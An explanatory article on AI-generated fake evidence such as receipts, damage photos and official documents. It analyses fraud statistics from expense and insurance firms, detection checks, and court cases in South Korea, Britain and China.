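# AI-Generated Imitations of Evidence: Surveillance Footage, Receipts and Official Documents

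## Why footage, receipts and official papers are accepted as proof

AI-generated imitations of evidence are images, video clips and documents made with a generative model in a form that people ordinarily take as proof. They include receipts, photographs of damaged goods, security-camera and body-camera clips, identity cards and official notices. Some people make them to get money or to open an account in another person's name, and others to gain an advantage in a dispute or attract an audience online.

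An *evidentiary format* is a kind of image, clip or document that people treat as proof because of how such items are normally produced. For example, an employee buys lunch on a work trip, photographs the till receipt and uploads the picture to the company's expense system. The approver, who was not in the restaurant, sees a merchant's name, a date, a few items and a total, and pays the claim. The picture alone doesn't establish that anyone bought lunch. The approver relies on knowing that, in the past, almost all receipts that looked like this came from tills, which print them when somebody pays.

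People trust other formats because of how they are normally produced. A security camera records whatever passes in front of it, whether or not anyone expects an incident. An identity card comes from an office that has checked the holder's details. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of image generators and synthetic visual evidence, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the authority of photographs to viewers' similar habit of associating them with optical capture, in which light from a real scene reaches a lens. In all these cases, people infer the process from the appearance. That inference is only as reliable as the link between the two, which generators weaken by producing the appearance without the process.

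An *acceptance channel* is the procedure by which a person or organisation accepts an item as proof. Examples include expense systems, insurers' claims portals and court filings. Channels differ widely in what they can check. A bank that receives a screenshot of a transfer can look for the transfer in its own ledger. An employer that receives a photograph of a restaurant receipt cannot check the restaurant's sales records, although it may have a card statement to compare. A forgery of the same quality can therefore fail in one channel and succeed in another.

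### Origin, event and honest use

Anyone who receives footage, a receipt or an official paper has three questions to answer: where the file came from, whether the event or transaction took place, and whether the person submitting the file is using it honestly. People treat these as one question because the answers often agree, but a satisfactory answer to one does not guarantee a satisfactory answer to the others.

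An employee can make a dishonest claim with a genuine receipt, for example by photographing one from a family dinner and filing it as a client meeting. Another employee, who has lost a receipt, might ask an AI generator for a replacement that shows the true amount. The replacement describes a real purchase, and the honesty of the claim depends on whether the employee tells the approver that the receipt was generated. Wu and colleagues report a case in which a video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, China, was correctly labelled as AI-generated. No such collapse had happened, and the authorities detained the person who published the video.

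*Provenance* is information about where a file came from and how it was changed. The main technical aids all concern origin. C2PA is an open technical standard for attaching a cryptographically signed record of origin and edits, publicly known as Content Credentials, to a media file. A watermark is a visible or invisible signal in the content that marks it as the work of a particular generator. A detector is software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. Even if all three worked perfectly, an employer checking a lunch receipt would still not know whether the lunch was for work. A missing watermark does not establish origin either, because the picture may come from a camera, from a generator that adds no watermark, or from a copy that has lost it.

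### Two kinds of error

*False acceptance* means treating a fabricated item as genuine, and *false rejection* means treating a genuine item as fabricated. Most public discussion concerns false acceptance, but when a system rejects an honest claimant's real photograph, the claimant also suffers a loss and may have no better proof to offer.

Catching more fakes tends to mean wrongly flagging more genuine items, and where fakes are rare, most of the flagged items can be genuine. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 receipts, of which 100 are fabricated, and a check catches 90% of the fabricated ones while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It flags 90 fakes and 198 genuine receipts, so more than two thirds of the employees who have to explain themselves have done nothing wrong. These figures are invented, but any channel with mostly honest users faces the same problem.

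People can also cause false rejection deliberately. In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) named the *liar's dividend*, the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake once everyone knows that fakes are easy to make. If the public has never heard of convincing fakes, a person incriminated by a real recording sounds absurd denying it. The denial becomes more plausible as the public learns about fakes, so the dividend grows when campaigns succeed in teaching people to be careful. Chesney and Citron distinguish this kind of denial from producing altered footage that seems to contradict the accusation, which is riskier because somebody may expose the forgery.

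The tactic has spread further in politics than in litigation. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* lists Myanmar, Gabon, India and Spain among the places where governments or politicians have disputed damaging recordings or images, and adds that attempts to use the tactic in court have failed. Courts, unlike social media feeds, have rules for testing a disputed exhibit and long experience with ordinary forgeries.

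### From artifact to consequence

Wu and colleagues organise these possibilities into a framework with four elements. The *artifact* is the file, and the *asserted claim* is what somebody says the file shows. The *acceptance channel* is where the claim is used to make a decision, and the *consequence* is the result of a wrong decision. With the till receipt, the artifact is a photograph of a slip, and the asserted claim is that the employee paid this amount at this restaurant for work. The channel is the expense system, and the consequence is a reimbursement the company did not owe. The review describes four settings in this way.

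| Setting | Artifact and asserted claim | Acceptance channel | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis and politics | A scene or a picture of a public figure, offered as a real event | Social feeds, news coverage, accounts that look official | Public action on a false premise, damaged reputations |
| Finance and identity | A document, screenshot or selfie, offered as proof of payment or identity | Accounts payable, customer onboarding, identity checks | Lost money, account access for the wrong person |
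| Medicine | A synthetic or edited scan, offered as a patient's own | Clinical assessment, patient records | Wrong diagnosis, corrupted records |
| Law and contracts | An altered document or image, offered in support of a claim | Contract approval, disputes, review of evidence | Invalid approval, unjustified decision |

The scheme is useful because it separates the artifact from the claim made about it. An image of an invoice may be a template or a classroom demonstration, and it becomes a forgery when someone presents it as a record of a debt. The developer of a generator sees the request for the artifact but often not the claim, which may be made days later in another company's software.

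The framework also accounts for cases in which image quality was not the main factor, since a viewer who is in a hurry or trusts the source may not examine the image at all. In July 2026 Google added an image-generation tool to Google Earth and withdrew it within a day, after press tests and coverage showed how misleading reconstructions could circulate from a mapping interface that people trust. In May 2023 a synthetic image of an explosion near the Pentagon coincided with a brief dip in the stock market before officials denied the story.

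Wu and colleagues say their narrative review of public sources cannot estimate how common any of this is, so the pathways in the table show plausible routes to harm but not their frequency. Most of the pathways also begin with a fake that someone believes. The review mentions the liar's dividend elsewhere, but it fits awkwardly into these pathways because it involves dismissing real evidence as fake.

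### Forgery before generators

People could fake all of these formats before 2022. Photographers staged scenes and retouched images, first in the darkroom and later with editing software. Websites offered receipt templates that visitors could fill in with any merchant and total. Putting a false caption on a real photograph required no equipment. Chesney and Citron write that parties to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes used falsified evidence of civilian casualties, well before anyone could generate a video.

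Digital forgery was already common in identity checks when the current image models arrived. The identity-verification company Entrust, whose figures Wu and colleagues cite, classed 57.46% of the document fraud it detected between September 2023 and August 2024 as digital forgery. This figure does not measure AI fraud, because it does not separate generated documents from those altered in an ordinary image editor. It also covers only the fraud that Entrust caught among its own customers.

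The Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation, once tried to convince Americans of a chemical disaster in Louisiana and an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta. Chesney and Citron attribute the limited reach of both hoaxes to their lack of supporting evidence and to how easily people could verify the facts. An AI generator can now supply the missing evidence in seconds, though the facts are still as easy to check, for example by telephoning the chemical plant.

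Older methods of forgery took skill or time, and usually some of both. Matching a typeface or the fall of a shadow took practice, and template websites produced receipts that looked alike. For a small expense claim, the effort could easily outweigh the reward. Many processes for accepting evidence relied on this, whether or not anyone had written it down.

### What generators can do in late 2026

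Legible text matters most for documents. Earlier image models distorted letters and produced meaningless words, so people could spot a generated receipt at a glance. In *TextRich*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 as capable of readable text in structured layouts. They used it to build a test set of 6,109 generated images, including 1,095 receipts as well as tables and app screenshots. Of the five detectors they ran without further training, four missed more than 80% of the generated images, while the fifth detected about 81%.

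A second change is that image models can now produce several pictures that agree with one another. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and can keep five characters consistent across pictures. An assessor who receives four photographs of the same dented car, from four angles, will naturally treat their agreement as support for the claim. Wu and colleagues warn that such agreement is weak corroboration when all the pictures may derive from the same references. They add that models that search the web while composing an image can put a real street sign or company emblem in a scene that never took place, so verifying the sign does not confirm the event.

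Users can also edit images through conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes a model that changes a single element, such as a background or a piece of text, while preserving the rest of the image and keeping earlier changes intact over several rounds. A file submitted as proof may therefore be a true photograph in every respect but one, so there is no clear answer to whether it is AI-generated. OpenAI acknowledges part of the risk in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which says that the model's heightened realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events.

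Generating an image now costs so little that price is hardly a consideration. Google's *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash* gives a price of $0.034 for an image about a thousand pixels across, delivered in four seconds. A dollar therefore buys about thirty images. The larger models cost slightly more. The Decoder's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite for fast AI images* lists Nano Banana 2 at $0.067 and Nano Banana Pro at $0.134. Volume has grown accordingly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, up from the 3 billion it reported in September. That count covers images of every kind and does not measure misuse.

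Video is more expensive and less dependable. Google launched Gemini Omni Flash at $0.10 per second of output, or a dollar for a ten-second clip. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) puts the standard length at 15 to 30 seconds and treats generated sound as a standard feature. The introduction to a comparison of video models by the Chinese outlet DoNews, *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, relays complaints from working creators that a character's face changes between shots and that the lettering on shop signs comes out as nonsense. A security-camera clip is usually one short shot from a fixed position, so there is less chance of a face changing between shots.

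The models fall into two groups that matter for control. A *hosted model* runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests and outputs. The main hosted image models of late 2026 are OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.6, Google's Nano Banana family, xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0, Alibaba's Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0. The main hosted video models include Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, Kling 4.0, Seedance 2.5 and Vidu Q4 Preview. OpenAI shut down its video model, Sora, in the first half of 2026, though DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) reported in November that a restart seemed likely.

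An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best-known for images are Qwen-Image 2.1, Ideogram 4.0 and Tencent's HunyuanImage-3.0, and gen-ai.news reports that at least one open-weight video model ranks among the top three in blind votes by viewers. Qwen-Image 2.1 takes up to ten reference images and edits parts of a picture locally, so the abilities described above are no longer confined to hosted services. When people run an open-weight model themselves, its developer does not receive their requests and so cannot refuse them. The licence may restrict what users do, as Ideogram's does by barring commercial use of the weights, but someone prepared to commit fraud is unlikely to obey it.

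## Receipts in expense claims

OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, but as Willison noted in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), ChatGPT users could not make images with it until 25 March 2025. Within days, some were posting fake receipts. The Daily Dot's *The era of fraud is here* (2025) quotes an X user who wrote that too many real-world checks relied on "real images" as proof, and added, "That era is over." Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025) reports that the generator produced plausible receipts and job offers in the outlet's own test. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts*, the early fakes looked a little too clean and sometimes got the sums wrong. OpenAI defended allowing such images, pointing to its usage policies and the metadata in its files.

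Anant Kale, who runs AppZen, a company whose software audits employees' expense claims, also saw the posts. He told the New York Times that faking a receipt had become far too easy, in a story that Malaysia's The Star ran as *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it's AI vs AI* (2025). AppZen immediately began building a tool to detect receipts made with chatbots. The expense app Expensify added ways to detect them in April 2025, and in September the expense platform SAP Concur extended a similar feature to every user of its auditing tool.

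Expense systems are vulnerable to AI-generated receipts because many of them automatically approve claims below a set amount. No human looks at those receipts, so even a poor fake can succeed.

### What AppZen counted

According to AppZen, none of the documents it flagged as fraudulent in March 2025 were AI-generated. The share was about 14% in September 2025, according to the Financial Times story *New image-generating AIs are being used for fake expense reports* (Criddle, 2025). By mid-May 2026 it was 70.8%. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026), an article in the trade publication Accounting Today, reported that AI had replaced template websites as the leading way to fake a receipt.

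PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) gives the counts behind the latest figure. AppZen found 1,471 AI-generated receipts, which 745 employees at 174 companies had submitted for a total of $148,143. That is about two receipts and $199 per employee, or $101 per receipt. Fakes made from templates averaged $182.

AppZen's chief technology officer, Kunal Verma, attributes the lower amounts to cost. In *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Drive Most Expense Fraud*, Thrift (2026) quotes him as saying that AI changed the pattern from one fake "big enough to be worth the risk" to many tiny ones. Thrift and Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* report individual cases that vary much more than the overall average suggests.

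| Who submitted the receipts | AI-generated receipts | Total claimed | Average per receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 745 employees | 1,471 | $148,143 | $101 |
| 142 employees of one of the ten largest US companies, in 22 countries | 340 | $34,953 | $103 |
| One employee of a European optical retailer, over 15 expense reports | 45 | Under $2,250 | Just under $50 |
| One telecom employee in Australia | 11 | $12,900 | $1,173 |

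Thrift also gives a median of $32, so the smaller half of the receipts, about 736 of them, were for $32 or less each. Those receipts added up to at most about $23,600, or 16% of the total, which leaves at least 84% of the money in the larger half. Verma's description of a pile of tiny claims therefore fits most of the receipts but not most of the money.

Verma also told Treasury News Network that the claims are "deliberately sized" to fall below approval thresholds. The amounts are consistent with that, but $32 is also an ordinary price for lunch, and the totals alone cannot show why an employee chose a particular sum.

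### What the 70.8% does not measure

The figure is a share of the fake documents that AppZen flagged, although the titles of the PYMNTS and Thrift articles present it as a share of expense fraud. It excludes genuine receipts filed for private spending, and it does not measure the proportion of all claims that are false. Verma told Treasury News Network that fake receipts remain "an extremely small percentage" of what employees submit.

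The AI-generated share of fake receipts could also rise without any increase in cheating. If everyone who used a template website switched to a chatbot, the share would go from 0% to 100% while the number of fakes stayed the same. Chris Juneau, head of product marketing at SAP Concur, describes a similar shift, saying that AI "isn't increasing the frequency of expense fraud" but is changing how people commit it. But AppZen told the New York Times in September 2025 that it was catching about 30% more fraudulent receipts than in May 2024, and the research director of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners said that members had described a rise in volume. AppZen's figure is weak evidence that fraud increased, since the company was improving its detection over the same months.

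Better detection can greatly change these counts. Skift's *Business Travel Faces a Deluge of AI-Generated Expense Fraud* (2025) reports that SAP Concur was finding 18 times more suspected AI receipts after it introduced a new checker. AppZen's starting point of 0% calls for the same caution, because the new generator was available for only the last week of March 2025 and AppZen had not yet built its tool for chatbot receipts. Part of the climb to 70.8% may therefore come from AppZen catching fakes it would have missed earlier.

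The figures exclude fakes that AppZen still misses. The true share of AI-generated receipts among fakes would be higher than 70.8% if they are harder to catch than template ones, and lower if the software wrongly flags some genuine receipts as AI-generated. The press reports don't include the error rates needed to estimate the true share. AppZen also sells the detection software, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem look large and new.

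The sources also disagree about dates. Thrift says that AppZen found the 1,471 receipts over the previous 12 months, while TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* places them in the 14 months from March 2025. PYMNTS describes the 70.8% as based on those receipts, which would make it an average for the whole period. That is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times figure of 14% for September 2025. More likely, 70.8% was the level in mid-May and 1,471 is a running total. The September figure is uncertain too, because the New York Times reported a share of about 30% early that month, roughly double the Financial Times figure. The gap may arise because the New York Times referred to fraudulent receipts and the Financial Times to fraudulent documents, a broader category.

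Other companies report AI-generated receipts as a share of all receipts, and their figures are much smaller. Expensify told the New York Times that it detected hundreds of AI-generated receipts a month among the millions it processed, which is fewer than one in a thousand. SAP Concur's tool flagged about 1% of the receipts it reviewed as "potentially" AI-generated, so an unknown number of those were genuine. Criddle also reports that the finance company Ramp flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices within 90 days. Articles about AI receipts often repeat that sum, although it covers invoices and Ramp did not say how many were AI-generated.

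The known losses are small by the standards of expense fraud. The fraud examiners' association regularly surveys its members about the largest workplace fraud each has recently investigated. In its latest survey, about 13% of cases involved inflated or invented expenses, with a median loss of $50,000. The total in AppZen's count is about three times that median.

### What employees admit

Surveys can reach people who have faked receipts without being caught by software. In May 2026, the market-research agency Atomik Research surveyed 1,000 professionally employed adults in the United States and 1,000 in the United Kingdom for Emburse, which sells expense software. Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI* (2026) reports that 40% of the US respondents had used AI to generate a fake receipt for a business expense, compared with 29% of the UK respondents and 34% overall.

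The American figure combines the 19% who had invented a purchase, the 15% who had raised the value of a real one, and the 6% who had replaced a lost receipt for a genuine purchase. Thrift and PYMNTS treat these as percentages of the people who admitted making a fake, but they add up to 40, so they must be percentages of all the Americans surveyed. Nearly half of those who admitted making a fake had therefore invented a purchase, and about one in seven had replaced a lost receipt.

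Emburse's publications word the finding in three ways, so it is difficult to establish what people were asked. The American press release refers to using AI "to generate a fake receipt". Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI* says that British respondents had used it to "generate or manipulate" receipts "to top up their salary", which would exclude anyone replacing a lost receipt. Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026) describes the 19% as people who obtained more than they had spent on a purchase, not people who invented a purchase. A respondent who had used an AI tool to sharpen a blurred photograph of a receipt might answer yes if asked about manipulating receipts but no if asked about generating fake ones.

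Self-report has other limits. Some people will not admit to fraud even in an anonymous survey, and others click through an online questionnaire without much thought. It looks doubtful that 9% of respondents had built their own AI tools for generating fake receipts, as they said they had. The stated margin of error, three percentage points, covers only chance variation in who was sampled. An employment lawyer writing on the Connecticut Employment Law Blog repeats the numbers but calls the survey's basis "a bit sketchy".

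The survey's 40% is also far higher than the share of employees AppZen caught. At the very large company in the table, AppZen identified 142 employees, a fraction of 1% if the company employs at least tens of thousands of people, as companies of that size do. Some difference is expected, because the survey asked whether people had ever done this, and some respondents may have made a receipt without submitting it. AppZen surely missed many fakes as well. But these explanations would have to account for a very large gap, so the survey is better evidence that the practice is familiar than of how common it is.

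### Replacing a lost receipt

A generated replacement for a lost receipt misleads the approver unless the employee discloses it, even though the company owes the money. AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts* acknowledges that some of the fakes it finds are attempts to recreate "a legitimately lost receipt". Such a replacement can look exactly like a receipt for an invented purchase, and the requests to the generator can be identical too.

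Kale told the New York Times that employees often make their first fake to replace a lost receipt for a genuine expense, then do it again when nobody notices. This is plausible, but AppZen mostly learns about people whose behaviour gave them away. It is much less likely to notice someone who faked only one receipt, so its experience probably overstates how often a first fake leads to more.

In Serious Insights' *Anant Kale, CEO and Co-Founder of AppZen on AI and Fraud*, Kale says that many employers now prohibit AI-generated or reconstructed receipts, even when the employee really spent the money. Under a ban, approvers don't have to judge motives, and employees know what is allowed. But it works badly if the company refuses every claim without a receipt, because an honest employee who has lost one must then either break the rule or bear the cost. A signed statement that the receipt is missing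 would give the approver the same information without the forgery, and a card record would often confirm the payment.

### Checks that do not rely on the picture

A company can compare a claim with records that the employee did not supply. The most direct method is card matching, in which software reads the merchant, date and total from the receipt and looks for a card transaction with the same details. The payment processor records company card purchases independently of the employee, so an invented purchase has no matching transaction, and an inflated receipt shows a higher total than the card record. The University of Michigan's *Latest Emburse Enterprise Updates & Enhancements* describes a simple version in which the system prompts the employee to add the actual card transaction if the last four card digits on an uploaded receipt match their university card.

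Card matching is a weaker defence than PYMNTS suggests in calling it the only one left. Cash leaves no card record. A personal card does, but the employer cannot see it, and a statement the employee submits could also be fake. A match confirms that a payment took place but usually not what the employee bought, so a gift and a box of printer paper from the same shop can look the same.

Merchant records cover some of these gaps. Kale says that AppZen checks whether the merchant exists at the stated address and whether its prices and taxes are in the expected range. This exposes an invented restaurant but not an invented meal at a real one, and Criddle saw fakes whose items matched real menus. New and very small merchants are even harder to check because there is little to compare them with. *Expenses fraud* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes a stronger arrangement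 that companies are piloting, in which the merchant sends a digital receipt straight to the employer's system, so the employee never handles it. This only works where the merchant takes part.

Travel data can show that an employee was not at the location on a receipt. AppZen once found a batch of AI-generated receipts for flights and hotels in Bangkok, a city the employee had not visited. ICAEW similarly recommends comparing claims with diaries. Neither check would catch a false lunch claim from a real trip or from the employee's home town. Both can also make honest employees look suspicious if their plans changed at the last minute.

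Comparing an employee's claims can provide further evidence. Kale's software checks for the same waiter's name or the same layout on receipts from different places. Business Travel News' *AI Auditing Fraud Detection Tops Satisfaction Levels* gives the example of a cash dinner claimed without a receipt for exactly $1 less than the amount that requires one. One such claim breaks no rule, but software can detect when the same employee makes them repeatedly. An isolated small fake forms no pattern, and Kale lists it among the hardest cases.

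Random audits are also likely to miss people who submit only a few fakes. Thrift suggests reviewing 10% of the claims that would otherwise go through automatically. If each claim has a one-in-ten chance of selection, someone who submits 45 fakes has a 99% chance of having at least one reviewed. For someone who submits two, the average in AppZen's count, the chance is 19%. The reviewer must still recognise the fake or find a record that contradicts it.

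All of these checks reject some legitimate claims. The chemical manufacturer IFF found that its new auditing software was flagging employees for buying a bottle of water from a hotel minibar, because somebody had set it to reject every minibar expense. IFF changed the rule to allow small amounts. At the lighting company Signify, 10% to 15% of expense reports still need a manual audit after the software has checked them. Fewer than 30% of the corporate travel buyers surveyed by Business Travel News use AI for this work.

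Some companies have tried to avoid reimbursement. TechFinitive reports that Sofidel, a tissue-paper manufacturer with 7,000 employees, gave its staff prepaid cards so that they no longer pay for business expenses themselves and claim the money back, which removes the claim that a false receipt would support. But the cards do not show whether a purchase was for work. In Emburse's survey, 27% of the American respondents said that financial pressure had led them to pass off a personal purchase as a business expense. A person can do this even with a genuine receipt and card payment.

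## Damage photos and paperwork in insurance and refund claims

An insurance claim usually relies on a photograph of the damage, and many insurers now let customers handle the whole claim from a phone. A driver who dents her car on a bollard, for example, opens a claim in the insurer's app, describes the accident and uploads pictures of the dent, perhaps with a garage's invoice. Software or a human assessor estimates the repair cost from the pictures. If the amount is small and nothing looks unusual, the system may approve the claim automatically. Otherwise, a claims handler reviews it. Once the claim is approved, the insurer pays the driver or the garage.

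False evidence enters a claim when the claimant uploads photographs and documents. A photograph can show invented or exaggerated damage, an invoice can give a false repair price, and a police or hospital report can describe an event that never happened. The later steps mostly rely on what the claimant supplied, so a careful assessor who receives a fake photograph of a crushed door will accurately estimate the cost of repairing the damage shown, even though it isn't real.

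An insurer could send someone to inspect a damaged car, but handling the claim remotely saves the cost of that visit. An industry official quoted in The Korea Times' *Sophisticated AI-powered insurance fraud tests detection systems* (2026) said that filing by photo had unintentionally made forgery easier. The official added that insurers may overlook inconsistencies in smaller claims because AI edits are hard to detect in low-resolution images.

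### What insurers have disclosed

Articles about AI fraud often cite figures from three large British insurers. Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* (2026) and Aviva (2026) cover the calendar year 2025. Allianz's best-known figure is older and comes from Business Wire's 2024 press release, *Allianz Prevents 29% More Fraud and Announces Partnership With Clearspeed*. *Allianz turns to AI to tackle huge spike in insurance fraud* (Garlick, 2025) gives a newer total for the company.

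| Insurer | What the figure counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz | Cases in which somebody used an app to distort a real image, video or document | 2021–22 to 2022–23 | Up 300% |
| Allianz | Scams of all kinds | First half of 2025 | £92.6 million, up 34% on a year earlier |
| Admiral | All detected fraud in motor, home and travel claims | 2025 | £86.8 million, up 71% from £50.9 million in 2024 |
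| Aviva | All suspected claims fraud, including Direct Line for the first time | 2025 | £233 million from more than 18,400 claims |

Only the 300% figure concerns manipulated media, and it predates the current generators. PetaPixel's *Fraudsters Are Editing Photos of Damaged Vehicles to Claim Insurance* (2024) gives the years and describes the tools as phone editing software and Adobe Photoshop. A footnote in the press release says the figure relates to contrived motor accidents. The release doesn't give the number of cases, so the rise could be from 10 to 40 or from 1,000 to 4,000. Howden's *Fraudsters turn to AI to fake insurance claims* nevertheless cites a 300% rise at an unnamed global insurer, almost certainly this one, as an example of what has happened since AI image generators became popular.

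In the release's example, fraudsters copied a tradesman's photo of his van from social media, added a crack to the front bumper and submitted a claim in his name to LV=, an Allianz brand, with a false repair invoice for more than £1,000. This did not require generative AI. LV='s investigators found the original picture.

Admiral attributes its increase to customers exaggerating claims and to its own improved detection. Its list of doctored images includes a designer watch that an AI filter made to look damaged, but also two images edited in Photoshop and pictures of broken luggage taken from the internet. BBC's *Fake damage and imaginary watches*, which draws on documents from Admiral, adds a gold and diamond watch that never existed. The BBC also attributes damage on the back of a car to AI, whereas Admiral lists damage to the rear of a vehicle as "added in photoshop". If these are the same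 picture, both accounts could still be right, because Photoshop now has generative features.

We cannot compare Aviva's total with earlier years, because Aviva bought Direct Line in July 2025. Aviva's *Fraud on the rise but fraudsters facing the consequences* (2025) reported just over £60 million for the first half of that year. Doubling that gives about £120 million, and Direct Line probably accounts for much of the difference between that figure and the total. Aviva says a growing number of claims, especially motor claims, come with AI-generated images or manipulated documents, but it does not publish a count.

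OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, wrongly attributes Aviva's whole total to AI-made accident scenes and documents. It also calls the total a financial loss, although Aviva had detected these claims. South Korea's financial regulator recorded 1.16 trillion won ($788 million) of insurance fraud in 2025, and it has no separate statistics on AI forgery either. The Korean industry believes AI is a major factor, but nobody there has measured it.

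### Cases that reached a court

On 24 December 2025, the Busan District Court in South Korea sentenced a man in his twenties to two years in prison. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Created Medical Certificates with ChatGPT and Demanded Insurance Payouts*, he had used ChatGPT to lengthen the hospital stays shown on genuine certificates, and had forged papers about an acquaintance's football injury in a similar way. Insurers paid him 150 million won, roughly $100,000, over 11 claims in about a year. The payouts averaged around $9,000, so small sums alone don't explain why the forgeries succeeded.

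The Korea Times describes a woman in her forties who filed 39 claims over three years, for conditions ranging from broken fingers to cancer. The individual documents apparently looked acceptable, but the number of claims made the insurer suspicious after she had obtained 25 million won. The insurer compared her papers with the hospitals' records and found that she had used AI to fabricate the layouts, seals and doctors' signatures.

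A British conviction from 2025 shows that a claimant could obtain a payout with false evidence made without AI. *'It was deepfakes setting me up' claims insurance scammer* (Araullo, 2025) reports that Jack Higgins said he had crashed a rented Range Rover in California in 2019. He supplied a forged Los Angeles police report, altered bank statements and pictures of a damaged car, and his insurer paid £59,987. An informant then told the insurer that Higgins had not left the country, and investigators found no record of him entering the United States. The pictures were real photographs of a wrecked car from a vehicle auction site, so software that looks only for signs of AI would have had nothing to detect.

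Higgins also tried to use the liar's dividend by denying that he had made the recorded phone calls to his insurer and suggesting that somebody had used deepfake technology. Forensic specialists matched the voice to his and found no sign of synthetic audio, and he later pleaded guilty.

### Invented scenes, added damage and brightened photos

A claimant can generate an entire scene, such as a wrecked car that does not exist, or add damage to a real photograph. But many people edit photographs without meaning to deceive, for example by brightening one so that a real dent is easier to see.

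Verisk, which sells fraud-detection software to insurers, commissioned surveys about such edits between December 2025 and January 2026. Its *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) covers 1,000 American adults who own a smartphone, computer or tablet, and 300 American claims professionals at manager level or above. Among the consumers, 52% considered it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see. Far fewer accepted exaggerating damage (15%), creating a photo of damage that never occurred (13%) or altering the amount on an invoice or receipt (11%).

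These answers measure attitudes, and people who approve of an edit may never make one. Careless clicking may also have inflated the low figures. The five least popular edits all drew between 11% and 15%, as would happen if about one respondent in ten had ticked every box. On the other hand, only 65% of consumers called it unacceptable to make damage look worse when responding to a general statement, so more people are doubtful or tolerant than the 15% suggests.

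Of the claims professionals, 58% were "very confident" that they could detect edits to real photos or videos, and 32% were very confident about detecting deepfakes. There is reason to doubt this confidence, because Milliman's *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud* reports that experienced professionals did no better than chance at spotting AI-manipulated damage photos. The respondents may have been thinking of their software, since 65% said they used automated detection tools from outside vendors. Yet 66% believed that digital media fraud goes undetected often or very often.

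An edited photo may be the harder kind to catch for a claims handler without good software, although the professionals' answers suggest the opposite. When somebody adds a dent to a picture of their own car, the model, number plate and driveway are all genuine and match the policy. If there was also a real accident, a witness or a garage can honestly confirm it, and only the severity of the damage is false. A detector that gives one score to the whole image may also miss the edit, because AI produced only a small part of the picture. A claim for an invented watch is easier to check, since the insurer can ask for a serial number or proof of purchase.

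Partial forgery also occurs in other formats. The Busan certificates began as genuine hospital papers. Kennedys' *Deepfakes in the insurance market* describes an accident claim supported by security-camera footage in which someone had changed the date, the time and the registration of the vehicle supposedly at fault.

Developers of image editors also have trouble handling requests to add damage to a photo, because they rarely know what the picture is for. In *The new face of insurance fraud*, Hall notes that some platforms refuse to make images they suspect are for fraud, while others have far fewer safeguards.

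Brightened photos create the opposite problem. Verisk's *The Democratization of Fraud* (2026), a sales paper for its detection software, advertises that the product finds even small, "harmless" adjustments that most consumers would not consider fraud. Suppose that, of 1,000 claimants, 20 add damage and 200 brighten a picture. Software that detects every edit and never flags an unedited picture would flag 220 people, of whom 200 had done nothing dishonest. A more sensitive detector would not solve this problem, because somebody still has to work out whether the edit changed anything that affects the payment.

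If an insurer wrongly decides that a claimant's evidence is fake, the claimant can lose a lot of money. Many property policies contain a clause that voids the whole policy if the customer intentionally misrepresents a material fact, so adding a few hundred pounds of damage to a genuine claim can forfeit all of it. Aviva says it rejects entire home claims once it uncovers exaggeration. According to the law firm Debevoise's briefing *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), insurers often pay the undisputed part of a claim and refuse the rest when the proof of fraud is not definitive.

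### Refunds and rentals

Online sellers face the same problem, though the sums are smaller and the sellers usually have no investigators. Lu reports that around China's Double 11 shopping festival in November 2025, shop owners described receiving AI-made pictures of damaged goods. Some buyers had photographed the fruit they received and used AI to make it look mouldy. Another buyer sent a picture of a rusty electric toothbrush.

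*Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim* (Li, 2025) describes the best-documented case. On 17 November, a customer bought eight live crabs from a seller surnamed Gao in Jiangsu province, and said the next day that six had arrived dead. The customer sent photos and videos, and Gao refunded 195 yuan ($27). She later noticed that the number of male and female crabs differed between the photos and the videos. According to China Daily (2025), she shared her doubts online, and the police investigated. They found that the buyer had faked the video with AI, detained the buyer for eight days and recovered the money.

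Asking for video had worked for another Chinese merchant. NDTV reports that a buyer demanded a full refund for a mug covered in web-like cracks, then withdrew the demand as soon as the merchant requested a video. The merchant later ran the photo through an AI detector, which gave a 92% probability that it was artificial. The withdrawal suggests the claim was false, though a buyer might also drop a small claim to avoid the bother. The crab buyer easily supplied a video, so a recorded clip is no longer much of an obstacle. A live call would be harder to fake, because the seller could ask the buyer to turn the mug over.

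A lawyer quoted by China Daily said that platforms do not have to verify buyers' evidence thoroughly, because they lack knowledge of the transaction. The seller knows more, but sellers told NDTV that platforms often side with buyers. Requiring buyers to return the item would remove most of the incentive to lie about damage to a mug, but it makes less sense for perishable goods such as dead crabs.

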